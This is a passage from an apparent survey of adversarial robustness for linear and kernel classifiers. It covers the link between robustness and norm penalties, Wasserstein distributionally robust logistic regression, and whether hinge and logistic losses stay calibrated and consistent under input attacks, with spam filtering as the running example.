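The usual l2 penalty treats disturbances in every direction alike. If one feature can vary ten times as far as the others, the matching penalty multiplies its weight by ten before taking the norm. Dividing that feature by ten before training has the same effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is why rescaling features to similar variances often helps.

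They also propose ways to choose c without testing many values on held-out data. If the total disturbance is random with a known distribution, the data miner can set c to its mean, because the penalty is proportional to c and so the average penalty equals the penalty at the mean. A more cautious data miner can choose a value that the total disturbance exceeds with a probability of, say, 5%. The penalised loss is then at least as high as the loss on the disturbed data with a probability of at least 95%. To find a suitable norm, Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. This measures ordinary variation, though, and an adversary may push in directions in which unattacked data hardly vary.

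Xu and colleagues think the penalty best suits noise-like disturbances. They use the theorem to explain an earlier finding that norm-regularised classifiers often outperform classifiers built to withstand a separate worst-case disturbance to each input, when the disturbance is neutral rather than adversarial.

*On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2014) extends the equivalence to SVMs that predict many linked labels at once, such as the part of speech of every word in a sentence. If the permitted disturbances form an ellipsoid, the extra penalty is again a dual norm. If they form a polyhedron, the penalty is linear in a transformed version of the weights. The robust SVM outperformed the ordinary one on real data that had drifted since training.

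### The counterexample for kernels

Many SVMs are nonlinear in the original input x because they replace it with a longer list of numbers Φ(x), which may be infinite, and apply a linear classifier to that list. The space of these lists is called the feature space. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the product Φ(x)·Φ(x′) directly, so the data miner never has to write out Φ(x).

The theorem still holds if the adversary can move each Φ(xᵢ) directly and the data are not separable in the feature space. But a spammer edits the message x, not Φ(x). Xu and colleagues link the two by showing that, for smooth kernels, a small change in x causes only a small change in Φ(x). Protection in the feature space then implies protection in the input space. This link fails without smoothness, as in their example of a kernel that equals 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. With that kernel,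 even the smallest edit moves Φ(x) by √2, and the SVM gives the same answer for every input outside the training set.

In an appendix, they claimed a stronger result for kernels whose value f(r) depends only on the distance r between two inputs and decreases as r grows. They claimed that moving x by up to c can raise a score exactly as much as moving Φ(x) by up to √(2f(0) - 2f(c)), the distance between the images of two inputs that are c apart.

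Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines" by H. Xu*, refuted this with the Gaussian kernel, for which every Φ(x) has length 1. If w = Φ(x) for some input x, the score at x is 1. The inner product of two vectors of length 1 is at most 1, so no change to x can raise the score. In the feature space, however, an adversary can move further along w. If f(r) = exp(-r²/2) and c = 1, the permitted distance is about 0.89, and the score can rise to about 1.89.

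The proof wrongly assumes that the images of real inputs come arbitrarily close to every point in the feature space. With the Gaussian kernel, they all lie on a sphere of radius 1. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi point out that nothing else in the paper uses this theorem, so the main results are unaffected. One direction of the claim also still holds, because an attack on x can never do more than the corresponding attack on Φ(x). A kernel SVM therefore guards against some attacks that no real input could produce. With a Gaussian kernel, it is also cautious because the training data are always separable in the feature space, which makes the penalised loss only an upper bound.

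### When every input can move

An adversary who alters every message is better described by a separate limit for each input. Suppose that it can move each one by up to ε. Under both hinge and logistic loss, the worst attack on example i lowers its margin as far as possible, to mᵢ - ε‖w‖∗, so the worst total loss is

Σᵢ ℓ(mᵢ - ε‖w‖∗).

The dual norm now appears inside the loss instead of being added to it. This formula is exact for both losses, whether or not the data are separable. It is also convex in w and b, so training remains tractable.

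The table applies each adversary to the three-point example, with w = 1, b = 0 and a budget or radius of 0.4.

| Adversary | Total hinge loss | Total logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.14 |
| Shared budget of 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.48 |
| Radius of 0.4 for each point | 3.3 | 2.66 |
| None, but with a penalty of 0.4‖w‖ | 2.9 | 2.54 |

With a separate radius, the points at -1.5 and -1 each add 0.4 to the hinge loss, and the point at 2 adds nothing because its margin stays above 1. The penalty matches the shared budget exactly under hinge loss but is slightly too high under logistic loss, because the slope of the logistic loss is always less than 1 in size.

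*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) applies the formula to the last layer of a neural network, which is a linear classifier whose inputs are computed by the earlier layers. The adversary can move those inputs by up to a set radius, which may differ between groups of examples. Earlier work approximated the worst attack with a single gradient-ascent step. The formula gives it exactly, so training can also learn each group's radius from held-out data.

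With more than two classes, their formula stays exact for hinge loss but becomes an upper bound for logistic loss. The multi-class hinge loss depends only on the highest-scoring rival to the true class, while the logistic loss depends on all the rivals, and one attack may not be able to raise all their scores at once. Suppose there are two rivals, all three classes score zero, and an attack d changes the rivals' scores by d and -d. With |d| ≤ 1, the largest possible logistic loss is ln(1 + e + 1/e), about 1.41. The formula gives 1.86 because it assumes that both rivals' scores rise by 1.

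### An equilibrium with the norm inside the loss

The formula describes a data miner who anticipates the attack. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) ask when the resulting classifier is also part of a Nash equilibrium. They consider logistic regression without an intercept or a penalty, against an adversary who can change every feature by up to ε. The robust objective then has ε times the l1 norm of the weight vector w inside the loss. If the minimising w has no zero entries, it forms an equilibrium with a simple attack that moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin.

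At such a minimum, the l1 norm has a well-defined slope, so the condition for the minimum is the same as for ordinary logistic regression on the attacked data. The data miner would therefore choose the same weights if it retrained on those data. The attack is also the best one against those weights, so neither player gains by deviating.

The condition on zero weights excludes cases like the non-robust features in Balcan and colleagues' game, which the equilibrium attack generally shifts by less than the full ε.

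### Why the inside term fades

Bose and colleagues credit the older link between l-infinity attacks and the l1 norm to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, whose 2015 paper on adversarial examples used logistic regression as a simple case. That paper compared the attack with l1 weight decay, an added penalty on the l1 norm of the weights. The two look similar but behave differently on examples that the classifier gets right with confidence.

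The next table shows how much an attack adds to the loss of a single example if it lowers the margin by 0.4.

| Original margin | Rise in hinge loss | Rise in logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| -5 | 0.4 | 0.398 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.003 |

An attack barely raises the loss on an example that is classified correctly with a large margin, so the inside term has almost no effect there. An added penalty of 0.4‖w‖ doesn't depend on the margins, so it would still pull the weights towards zero even if every training example were classified this way. If every input is further than ε from the boundary on the correct side, the data miner can bring the worst loss as close to zero as it likes by scaling up w and b, and the inside term places no limit on the size of the weights.

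The inside term can be the stronger of the two when the data are hard to classify. Its effective strength is ε times the sum of the slopes aᵢ at the attacked margins. Under hinge loss, each example with an attacked margin below 1 contributes ε, so 5,000 such examples with ε = 0.1 give an effective strength of 500. In objecting to separate limits, Xu and colleagues point out that if every input can move by the whole of a shared budget c, the equivalent penalty can be as large as c times the number of examples.

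Noise rarely pushes every input in the most harmful direction, which is an argument against modelling it with separate limits for each input. The argument is weaker for spam, where one sender may apply the same trick to thousands of messages. The added penalty is then less realistic than separate limits, because it assumes a total budget that does not grow with the number of messages.

### Logistic loss and slivers of probability

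For logistic loss, the added penalty is exact against a different adversary, one who can split an example into parts. In *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) treat the n training examples as a probability distribution that gives each example probability 1/n. The adversary can move any part of that probability to a new place. Each move is measured by the amount of probability multiplied by the distance it travels, and the smallest total needed to turn one distribution into another is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, between them.

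The adversary may choose any distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training data. If it cannot change labels and the features can take any real values, the worst average logistic loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(-mᵢ)) + ρ‖w‖∗.

This is logistic regression with an added norm penalty. If the loss is summed over the examples instead of averaged, the penalty's strength is nρ, which plays the same role as the shared budget c.

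The damage cannot be greater than this, because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size. To get close to the limit, the adversary needs margins so negative that the slope is almost 1 in size. It can reach them within its budget by moving a very small amount of probability a very long way. In the three-point example, suppose it uses its total budget of 0.4 to move part of the probability at -1.5.

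| Share of the point moved | Distance | Total logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.480 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 2.522 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 2.540 |
| Approaching 0 | No limit | Approaching 2.542 |

The adversary can push the loss as close as it likes to 2.542, the ordinary loss plus 0.4, but never reaches it. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) write out this kind of attack for regression, where a rule that predicts a number replaces the classifier.

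In the limit, the adversary can take the sliver from any example, even a confidently classified one, because the distance needed to get past the margin becomes negligible compared with the total distance the sliver moves. The added penalty is therefore exact for separable data too, under both logistic and hinge loss. Xu and colleagues needed non-separable data because their adversary had to move whole examples.

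This generality reduces realism. All the points in the example lie between -1.5 and 2, and no spammer would carry out an attack that moves 1% of one of them by 40. If each feature records whether a word is present, such a move is impossible, and the penalty overstates the damage. The 2017 paper allows for limits on the features, such as the range of a pixel's brightness, but it notes that, with logistic loss, restricting the adversary to a bounded region makes the exact problem intractable.

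The same adversary would behave differently if it wanted to cause errors. The 2015 paper shows how to calculate the worst error rate within the Wasserstein limit by linear programming. In the example, with labels fixed, the best use of a budget of 0.4 is to move 0.4 of the negative point at -1 to the boundary, a distance of 1. This raises the expected number of errors from 1 to 1.4. The attack targets the correctly classified example nearest the boundary and moves it no further than necessary, whereas the attack behind the penalty moves data as far as possible.

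### What if labels can change?

The 2015 paper also lets the adversary change labels, which uses κ of its budget for each unit of probability. Flipping a label turns a margin of m into -m, which raises the logistic loss by m. The best targets are therefore the examples that are correctly classified with the most confidence. Flipping does more damage per unit of budget than moving the input if m/κ is greater than ‖w‖∗, that is, if the example is on the correct side of the boundary and more than κ from it.

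In the three-point example with κ = 1, the adversary can use 0.4 of its budget to flip the label on 0.4 of the weight of the point at 2. This adds 0.8 to the total loss, twice as much as moving inputs can. At κ = 3, flipping adds less than moving inputs does, and the ordinary norm penalty is exact. For large data sets in general, the penalty alone is guaranteed to be exact only when κ is infinite.

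Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues doubt that an infinite κ is reasonable in most applications, because it implies that labels contain no mistakes and that the features fully determine them. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* calls the resulting justification of standard penalties counterintuitive for the same reason. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019) calls a finite κ more relevant in practice and develops a faster method for that case. The extra computing time was already modest on small problems. With 1,000 examples in the 2015 paper, penalised logistic regression took 4.2 seconds and the version that allows label changes took 9.2 seconds.

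In spam filtering, the assumption that labels are fixed is easier to defend as a description of the adversary than of the data. A spammer can rewrite a message but usually cannot change how the provider labelled it, though this no longer holds if spammers can open accounts and mark their own messages as legitimate. The data can contain wrong labels even without an attack, since users sometimes report newsletters they signed up for as spam.

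### Does the adversary have an equilibrium strategy?

A data miner who minimises the worst-case expected loss is playing a zero-sum game, but the result can be read as one half of a Nash equilibrium only if the adversary has a matching strategy. Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023) give conditions for this in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their adversary again changes the data distribution within a limited transport cost, but that cost need not be the plain distance.

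Under mild conditions, including a loss that is convex in w, the order of moves does not affect the value of the game. For the adversary to have an optimal strategy, the theorem also requires the loss to grow more slowly with distance than the transport cost. Hinge and logistic loss grow in proportion to distance, so neither meets this condition if the features are unbounded and the cost is the plain distance.

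Under logistic loss, the adversary can always do a little better against any nonzero weights by moving a smaller sliver further, as in the sliver attack. It therefore has no best reply, and there is no equilibrium with nonzero weights. Under hinge loss, it can still have a best reply, such as moving a whole misclassified example. If movement is measured by squared distance, long moves count for much more, so both losses meet the growth condition. Bounding the features also solves the problem. With either change, however, the worst loss is generally no longer the ordinary loss plus a simple norm penalty.

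When an equilibrium exists, the adversary's equilibrium attack has to remain effective against every classifier the data miner could choose. Several attacks may be best replies to a fixed classifier, doing equal damage to it, but they may not all meet this requirement.

Shafiee and colleagues illustrate the difference with images. Attacks calculated as best replies to the trained classifier produced images that could deceive only the algorithm, whereas the equilibrium strategy produced images that could also deceive people. This is plausible because a picture that defeats every available classifier has to lose some of the features that distinguish its class. Bose and colleagues use the same reasoning to design attacks on classifiers that the adversary has never seen.

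### Between an added penalty and an inside term

The shared budget and the separate radius are the p = 1 and p = ∞ cases of a limit on the p-Wasserstein distance, which weights each movement of probability by the distance moved raised to the power p. At p = 1, only the average distance matters, so the adversary can make large changes to a few examples. As p increases, long moves count for more relative to short ones. At p = ∞, no part of the distribution may move further than the limit, which is the same as a separate radius for every input.

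Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, work out the family for linear regression with squared error. Let rᵢ be the size of the prediction error on example i, and let δ be the Wasserstein limit. For p between 2 and infinity, the worst average loss is the largest value of

(1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ + tᵢ‖w‖∗)²

over all distances tᵢ ≥ 0 for which the average of tᵢᵖ is at most δᵖ. Each example has its own radius, and p controls how unequal the radii can be. Values of p below 2 are excluded because squared error grows faster than the transport cost, so a sliver sent far enough would cause an infinite loss.

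At p = ∞, every tᵢ equals δ and the norm sits inside each term. At p = 2, the adversary gives each example a radius in proportion to its error, and the formula simplifies to the square of

√(average squared error) + δ‖w‖∗.

The norm is then a penalty added to the root of the average squared error. When attacks are measured in the l-infinity norm, this is the square-root Lasso. For two examples with errors of 1 and 3 and δ‖w‖∗ = 1, the average loss is 5 before the attack, 10 at p = ∞ and about 10.5 at p = 2. The adversary does slightly more damage at p = 2 because it can direct most of its effort at the example with the larger error.

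These formulas are for regression, but the cases p = 1 and p = ∞ have counterparts in classification. With fixed labels and unbounded features, p = 1 gives hinge or logistic loss plus a norm penalty, while p = ∞ puts the norm inside the loss. Stefansson and colleagues cite a 2024 result that training against separate attacks on each input is equivalent to the p = ∞ case under mild conditions. They also report that a 2025 survey by Kuhn and colleagues proves that an equilibrium exists in that case when the permitted sets are compact, which in ordinary feature spaces means closed and bounded.

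A data miner may face both kinds of adversary at once, as when spammers disguise every message and the mix of mail also drifts. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) covers both, and limits the possible distributions to those close to a second data set as well as to the training data. If only the training data is used and the labels are fixed, the dual norm appears twice, once inside the loss for the attack on each input and once as an added penalty for the drift. In the three-point example, a radius of 0.4 and a total transport budget of 0.4 would together raise the logistic loss from 2.14 to 3.06.

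## Do hinge and logistic loss still work when inputs are attacked?

A data miner who expects the adversary to move every input by up to ε can build the worst attack into the hinge or logistic loss, and the training problem stays convex. But the data miner wants to minimise robust error, which counts every example that the classifier gets wrong or that the adversary can turn into an error. On unaltered data, calibration guarantees that a low enough surrogate loss brings the error rate close to its minimum, though this guarantee can fail under attack.

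### Why convex losses allow unsafe scores

If a linear classifier's weights have an l2 norm of 1, an example's margin equals its signed distance from the boundary. Robust error at radius ε is then the fraction of examples whose margin is at most ε. In the three-point example with w = 1 and b = 0, the margins are 2, -1.5 and 1. The robust error is 1/3 for any radius below 1, 2/3 for a radius from 1 up to 2, and 100% from 2 onwards.

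In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied which losses are calibrated for this target. They later rewrote the whole paper as a corrigendum. They consider classifiers without an intercept and inputs within distance 1 of the origin, so every score lies between -1 and 1.

Let p again be the probability that a given input has the label +1. If the score is above ε, the adversary cannot change the prediction, and the expected robust error is 1 - p. If the score is below -ε, the expected robust error is p. Any score in between has a robust error of 1, because the adversary can produce the wrong prediction whichever label is true. For a calibrated loss, the lowest expected loss among these in-between scores must be strictly higher than the lowest expected loss overall.

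Bao and colleagues proved that no convex loss meets this requirement. If p = 1/2, the expected loss at score s is the average of ℓ(s) and ℓ(-s), which is never below ℓ(0) when ℓ is convex. A score of zero therefore minimises any convex surrogate, although any attack on it succeeds. The table gives the expected losses for p = 1/2 and a radius of 0.5.

| Score | Robust error | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Shifted ramp loss |
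|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The hinge loss is the same for all these scores, while the logistic loss is lowest at zero. The ramp loss in the last column is not convex. In its usual form it equals 1 for margins up to -1, falls in a straight line to 0 at margin 1, and stays there. The column uses a version shifted one unit to the right, which starts to fall at margin 0 and reaches 0 at margin 2.

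The shift is essential because without it the ramp losses at s and -s always add up to 1, so at p = 1/2 every score is equally good. Bao and colleagues showed that the ramp loss is calibrated for radius ε if the shift is between 1 - ε and 1 + ε. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(margin)), is calibrated with any positive shift.

### What the simulations showed

To illustrate the difference, Bao and colleagues generated two clouds of points and relabelled as negative the positive points closest to the negative cloud. The best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss left 10.4% of points within 0.1 of its boundary, compared with 1.2% under a shifted ramp loss. But the hinge classifier made fewer ordinary errors. To get the relabelled points right, a classifier has to move its boundary towards the middle of the positive cloud, where the adversary can push more points across it.

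They then trained classifiers on 500 such points by gradient descent. The ramp and sigmoid losses brought the robust error close to its minimum, while the hinge and logistic losses did not. On narrower clouds without relabelling, every loss except the logistic brought the robust error close to its minimum.

The results on real images fit the theory less well. Bao and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to distinguish zero from each of the other nine digits, with a radius of 0.1. The robust error averaged 10.3% for the ramp loss, 11.4% for hinge, 13.0% for sigmoid and 28.6% for logistic. The hinge loss beat the sigmoid loss on seven of the nine digits, although the sigmoid loss is calibrated and the hinge loss is not. The ramp loss was not calibrated in this test either, because its shift was 0.5 and calibration at a radius of 0.1 requires a shift between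 0.9 and 1.1.

The corrigendum changed that range. The version published in 2020 allowed any shift between 0 and 2 because it defined calibration wrongly, taking the lowest expected loss over all inputs instead of at each input separately. The corrigendum keeps the theorem against convex losses, narrows the conditions for non-convex ones and replaces the simulations. It also withdraws the claim that every calibrated loss is consistent. A loss is consistent if driving its expected value to its minimum also drives the error to its minimum, whatever the distribution.

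### Calibration without consistency

The criticism that led to these changes came from Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. They also examined the obvious remedy of training on the loss after the worst attack. For a linear classifier with weights of norm 1, this only shifts the loss to the right by ε. The shifted loss is still convex, so a score of zero still gives the lowest expected loss when p = 1/2. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that convex losses computed after the worst attack are not calibrated for these classifiers.

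The first of the two papers proves that attacked convex losses also fail for many classes in which the scale is free. In these classes, a small score need not mean that an input is vulnerable. With weights of length 0.01, an input with a score of 0.04 is 4 units from the boundary, which is safe from most attacks. The proof requires the class to contain the classifier that scores every input zero and, for each input and either label, a classifier that assigns the input that label even under attack. Linear classifiers with an intercept and freely chosen weights satisfy both conditions.

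Another theorem in that paper also applies to the non-convex losses. For linear classifiers with weights of norm 1, no loss that is a continuous function of the margin is consistent for robust error, even if it is calibrated. Calibration is not enough because a linear classifier cannot choose each input's score separately, which is also the reason on unaltered data.

Awasthi and colleagues demonstrated this with points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and an adversary who can move each point by about 0.71. Points on the right half are positive, and those in the lower left quarter are negative. In the upper left quarter, each point is negative with probability 3/4. Weights pointing 45 degrees above the horizontal give the lowest robust error, 50%. Minimising the hinge, logistic, ramp or sigmoid loss instead gave an angle of about 8 degrees and a robust error of about 52.6%.

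With the hinge loss, this happens because no margin on this circle exceeds 1. The loss is therefore 1 minus the margin, and minimising it maximises the average margin over all points, including those too close to the boundary to be safe. These unsafe points make up half of the total under any classifier of this kind, and only the other half can affect the comparison of robust errors. At 45 degrees, that other half contains no points with uncertain labels.

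The harm is modest here, since robust error rises by only 2.6 percentage points. If nobody attacks, the classifier at 8 degrees is much better, misclassifying about 10% of points instead of 25%.

The second experiment used classes that a linear classifier can separate safely. The points lie on two vertical line segments about 0.22 apart, one for each class, and the attack radius is 0.1. A vertical boundary halfway between the segments withstands every attack, but minimising the same four losses produced strongly tilted boundaries that left 7% to 8% of points vulnerable. The positive segment extends upwards and the negative one downwards, so tilting the boundary raises the average margin.

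The fixed norm contributes to this failure. With weights of length about 112, the vertical boundary would have zero attacked hinge loss, which implies zero robust error. Restricting the weights to a short length can therefore stop the data miner from finding a perfect defence even when one exists.

Awasthi and colleagues identified two conditions under which a calibrated loss is consistent. Some classifier in the class must have zero robust error, and the lowest surrogate loss in the class must match the lowest that any function can achieve. In the second experiment, a ramp loss that reaches zero at a margin just above 0.1 satisfied both conditions and found the vertical boundary.

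They suggest that the lack of calibration may also explain why neural networks trained to resist attacks are much less accurate under attack than on ordinary data. But even the best possible classifier can lose accuracy under attack, as it does on the circle, so the gap alone is weak evidence against the loss.

### If the data miner can choose any function

On unaltered data, calibration and consistency are equivalent over all measurable functions. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that over this class too, convex losses are neither calibrated nor consistent when inputs are attacked.

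They also argued that some earlier work had used an unsuitable 0-1 loss, which counts a score of zero as an error for both labels. With that definition, a convex loss can fail even without an adversary. If a single input has either label with probability 1/2, a score of zero minimises the expected convex loss but counts as an error every time, while predicting either label is wrong only half the time. Meunier and colleagues treat a score of zero as a prediction of one class, so this problem does not affect their result.

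*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) presents a counterexample adapted from Meunier and colleagues. Positive and negative points are equally common and uniformly distributed over the same ball, and the adversary can move any point anywhere in the ball. The data miner can do no better than to give every point the same label, which results in a robust error of 50%.

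Suppose a classifier gives the centre of the ball a score of 1/n and every other point a score of -1/n. The adversary moves each negative point to the centre and each positive point away from it, so every prediction is wrong. The hinge loss under attack is 1 + 1/n, compared with a minimum of 1. With n = 100, the hinge loss is 1.01, and the logistic loss is 0.698, compared with a minimum of 0.693. As n grows, both losses approach their minimum while the robust error remains 100%.

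Without an attack, this classifier would be as good as any other, because both labels are equally likely everywhere. The adversary exploits the different predictions at nearby points. When scores are close to zero, changing their signs barely affects a continuous loss, so the data miner has almost no incentive to make nearby predictions agree.

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that this is the only obstacle. Under mild conditions on ℓ, a loss is consistent for robust error over all measurable functions exactly when some score s makes the average of ℓ(s) and ℓ(-s) lower than ℓ(0). The best scores then stay at least a fixed distance from zero, which rules out the counterexample.

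| Loss | Value at margin 0 | Lowest average of ℓ(s) and ℓ(-s) | Consistent under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic | 0.69 | 0.69 | No |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 (approached, not reached) | Yes |
| Ramp shifted by 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The result for the shifted sigmoid loss confirmed a conjecture by Meunier and colleagues. For the shifted ramp loss, the excess robust error is never more than the excess attacked loss.

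The shifted ramp loss is consistent over all measurable functions, but this guarantee does not extend to the classifiers a data miner usually chooses. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the loss is not consistent over linear classifiers with weights of norm 1.

### When convex losses keep their guarantee

The proofs against convex losses rely on inputs where p is 1/2. Massart's noise condition excludes these inputs by keeping p at least a fixed distance from 1/2. In the corrigendum, Bao and colleagues proved that hinge loss is then calibrated for robust error over their linear classifiers, however small that distance is. Whenever p is above 1/2, the expected hinge loss is lowest at the highest available score, which is safe if any score is.

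Logistic loss needs more certainty about the labels. Its best score, the log-odds, must be greater than the radius ε in absolute value. For ε = 0.1, p must be above about 0.525 or below about 0.475. For ε = 0.5, the limits are about 0.62 and 0.38.

This defence establishes calibration but not consistency, and calibration was not enough in the circle experiment. There, p was 1/4 in the upper left quarter and 0 or 1 elsewhere, so it was always at least 1/4 away from 1/2. Both hinge and logistic loss were therefore calibrated at the radius used, yet both chose the wrong angle. For linear classifiers, Massart's condition removes one cause of failure, but choosing all the scores with one set of weights remains difficult. The condition is also not necessary for good results, since hinge loss did well on narrow clouds that do not satisfy it.

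If the classifier can be any measurable function, the strongest guarantee applies when some function has zero robust error, for instance because the classes are more than 2ε apart. Meunier and colleagues proved that every loss calibrated on unaltered data is then consistent under attack. Frank's 2025 paper adds that the bounds for a Bayes error of zero carry over to attacked data, with the same factors of 1 for hinge loss and about 1.4 for logistic loss. The three-point example satisfies the zero-error condition for a radius of 0.2, because points with opposite labels are at least 0.5 apart. The guarantee does not help a linear classifier there, however, because the negative point lies between the two positive ones and no linear classifier can separate them.

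When the classes overlap, the guarantee depends on the adversarial Bayes classifier, which is the classifier with the lowest robust error. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proved that if the data have a density, hinge and logistic loss are consistent exactly when this classifier is essentially unique. This means that for any two classifiers with the lowest robust error, every classifier that matches them wherever they agree also has the lowest robust error.

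For example, suppose there is one feature, and each class makes up half of the data and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The means are 1 and -1. If the radius is below 1, the best classifier puts its boundary at zero and is essentially unique, so convex losses are consistent. At a radius of 0.5, its robust error is about 31%. If the radius is above 1, the data miner does best by giving every input the same label, and either label gives a robust error of 50%. Classifiers between these two, such as the one with its boundary at zero, are worse. The best classifier is therefore no longer unique, and convex losses are not consistent.

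In this example, the guarantee fails only when the adversary is so strong that no classifier beats a constant prediction. A feature becomes non-robust at the same threshold in the zero-sum game of Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues. If the normal distributions have the same mean but different variances, the best classifier is essentially unique at every radius.

Frank describes the uniform-ball counterexample as fairly atypical, and the examples with normal distributions support that view. But for some distributions, uniqueness fails at every positive radius even though the best classifier on unaltered data is unique. Nobody has a general method for checking uniqueness with more than one feature, so a spam filter's designer can't tell whether the guarantee holds.

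Frank's 2025 results show how quickly robust error falls with attacked loss when the guarantee holds. If p stays at least α from 1/2 under the distribution of the data after an optimal attack, the excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess attacked loss. For hinge loss the constant is about 1.3/α. With α = 1/4, it is 5.2 for hinge loss and 20 for logistic loss, so an excess loss of 0.001 guarantees a robust error within about 0.5 percentage points of the minimum for hinge loss and 2 for logistic loss. Frank notes that the general constant may be larger than necessary.

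Massart's condition can hold on the original data and fail after the attack. In the example with normal distributions and a radius below 1, the optimal attack moves the two classes towards each other by ε. As the radius approaches 1, the distributions nearly coincide and p is close to 1/2 for most inputs. Frank proved a weaker bound for this case, which becomes looser as the radius grows and gives no guarantee once the radius reaches 1.

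### The difficulty of optimising the alternatives

The ramp loss meets the criterion of Frank and Niles-Weed, but it brings back the optimisation problems that convex losses were meant to avoid. The three-point example with w = 1 shows this for a ramp loss that falls from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin 1. The total loss is 1 for intercepts between -1 and 0, rises to 2, stays there between 1 and 1.5, and falls back to 1 at 2.5. A gradient method that starts at an intercept of 1.2 stops there because the slope is zero, even though the loss is at its highest in the range.

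In a game, a ramp loss shifted in this way would describe a spammer's interests better in one respect. It is flat for negative margins, so an adversary who maximises it gains nothing by altering messages that already get through. But the existence and uniqueness theorems of Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer would no longer apply, because they require convex losses.

The difficulty goes deeper than the choice of loss. Computer scientists call the set of inputs on one side of a linear boundary a halfspace, and finding the linear classifier with the least robust error is the problem of learning a robust halfspace. If some linear classifier has zero robust error on the training data, the data miner can find one efficiently by solving the constraints

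yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖∗ for every i,

where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm. These constraints are convex, and satisfying them is the same as bringing the attacked hinge loss to zero.

With noisy labels, there may be no linear classifier that gets every example right under attack, so the data miner has to choose which examples to misclassify. Minimising errors under attack is at least as hard as minimising ordinary errors, which is NP-hard. On any finite data set, a small enough attack radius leaves the lowest achievable number of errors unchanged, so a fast method for the robust problem would also solve the ordinary one. Since convex problems are generally tractable, it would be surprising if minimising a convex loss always led to the best robust linear classifier.

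The kind of noise makes a large difference. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) gives an efficient algorithm for random label noise. For arbitrary noise, *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) gives an algorithm and a nearly matching hardness result. It also shows that l-infinity-bounded attacks are computationally harder to defend against than l2-bounded ones.

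## How does regularisation change error on new, perturbed data?

A penalty on large weights looks like an obvious defence, because an attack of a given size changes the score less when the weights are small. But robust error counts wrong predictions, and the size of the weights has no direct effect on those. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes neither the predictions nor the distance from each input to the boundary. In the norm that limits the attack, this distance is

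|w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗,

where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of w, so the factor cancels. A penalty can therefore reduce robust error only by changing the direction of w or the position of the boundary.

### How a penalty moves the boundary

In the three-point example with b = 0, reducing w from 1 to 0.1 makes an attack change the score only a tenth as much. But the score of the negative example at -1 also shrinks, from -1 to -0.1, so the adversary still has to move it by 1 to reach the boundary.

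von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, make the same point about neural networks. Anyone can rescale a network's scores without changing its predictions, so the steepness of the scores need not reflect where the boundary lies. Their bound on the error rate uses the average distance from inputs to the boundary, which rescaling leaves unchanged. In their experiments on images, this distance rose with test accuracy, while traditional measures based on norms were largely uninformative.

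A penalty can change the direction of w, even with only two features. Suppose there is a positive example at (2, 1) and a negative one at (-2, -1), and the data miner looks for the smallest weights that give both examples a margin of 1. The solution depends on the norm used to measure the size of the weights.

| Norm of w that the data miner minimises | Weights | Distance to boundary, l2 | Distance to boundary, l-infinity |
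|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | (0.4, 0.2) | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| l1 | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The l2 penalty protects better against l2 attacks, and the l1 penalty against l-infinity attacks, because an example with a margin of 1 is 1/‖w‖∗ from the boundary. This distance is greatest when the dual norm ‖w‖∗ is smallest.

A strong penalty can also move the boundary out of reach of any attack. With λ = 1 and hinge loss, the data miner's best reply in the three-point example labels every input positive. Its robust error stays at 1/3 at every radius, but only because it ignores the input, so no attack can change its predictions. The robust error of the classifier with w = 1 and b = 0 rises once the radius reaches 1.

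### A bound from the training data

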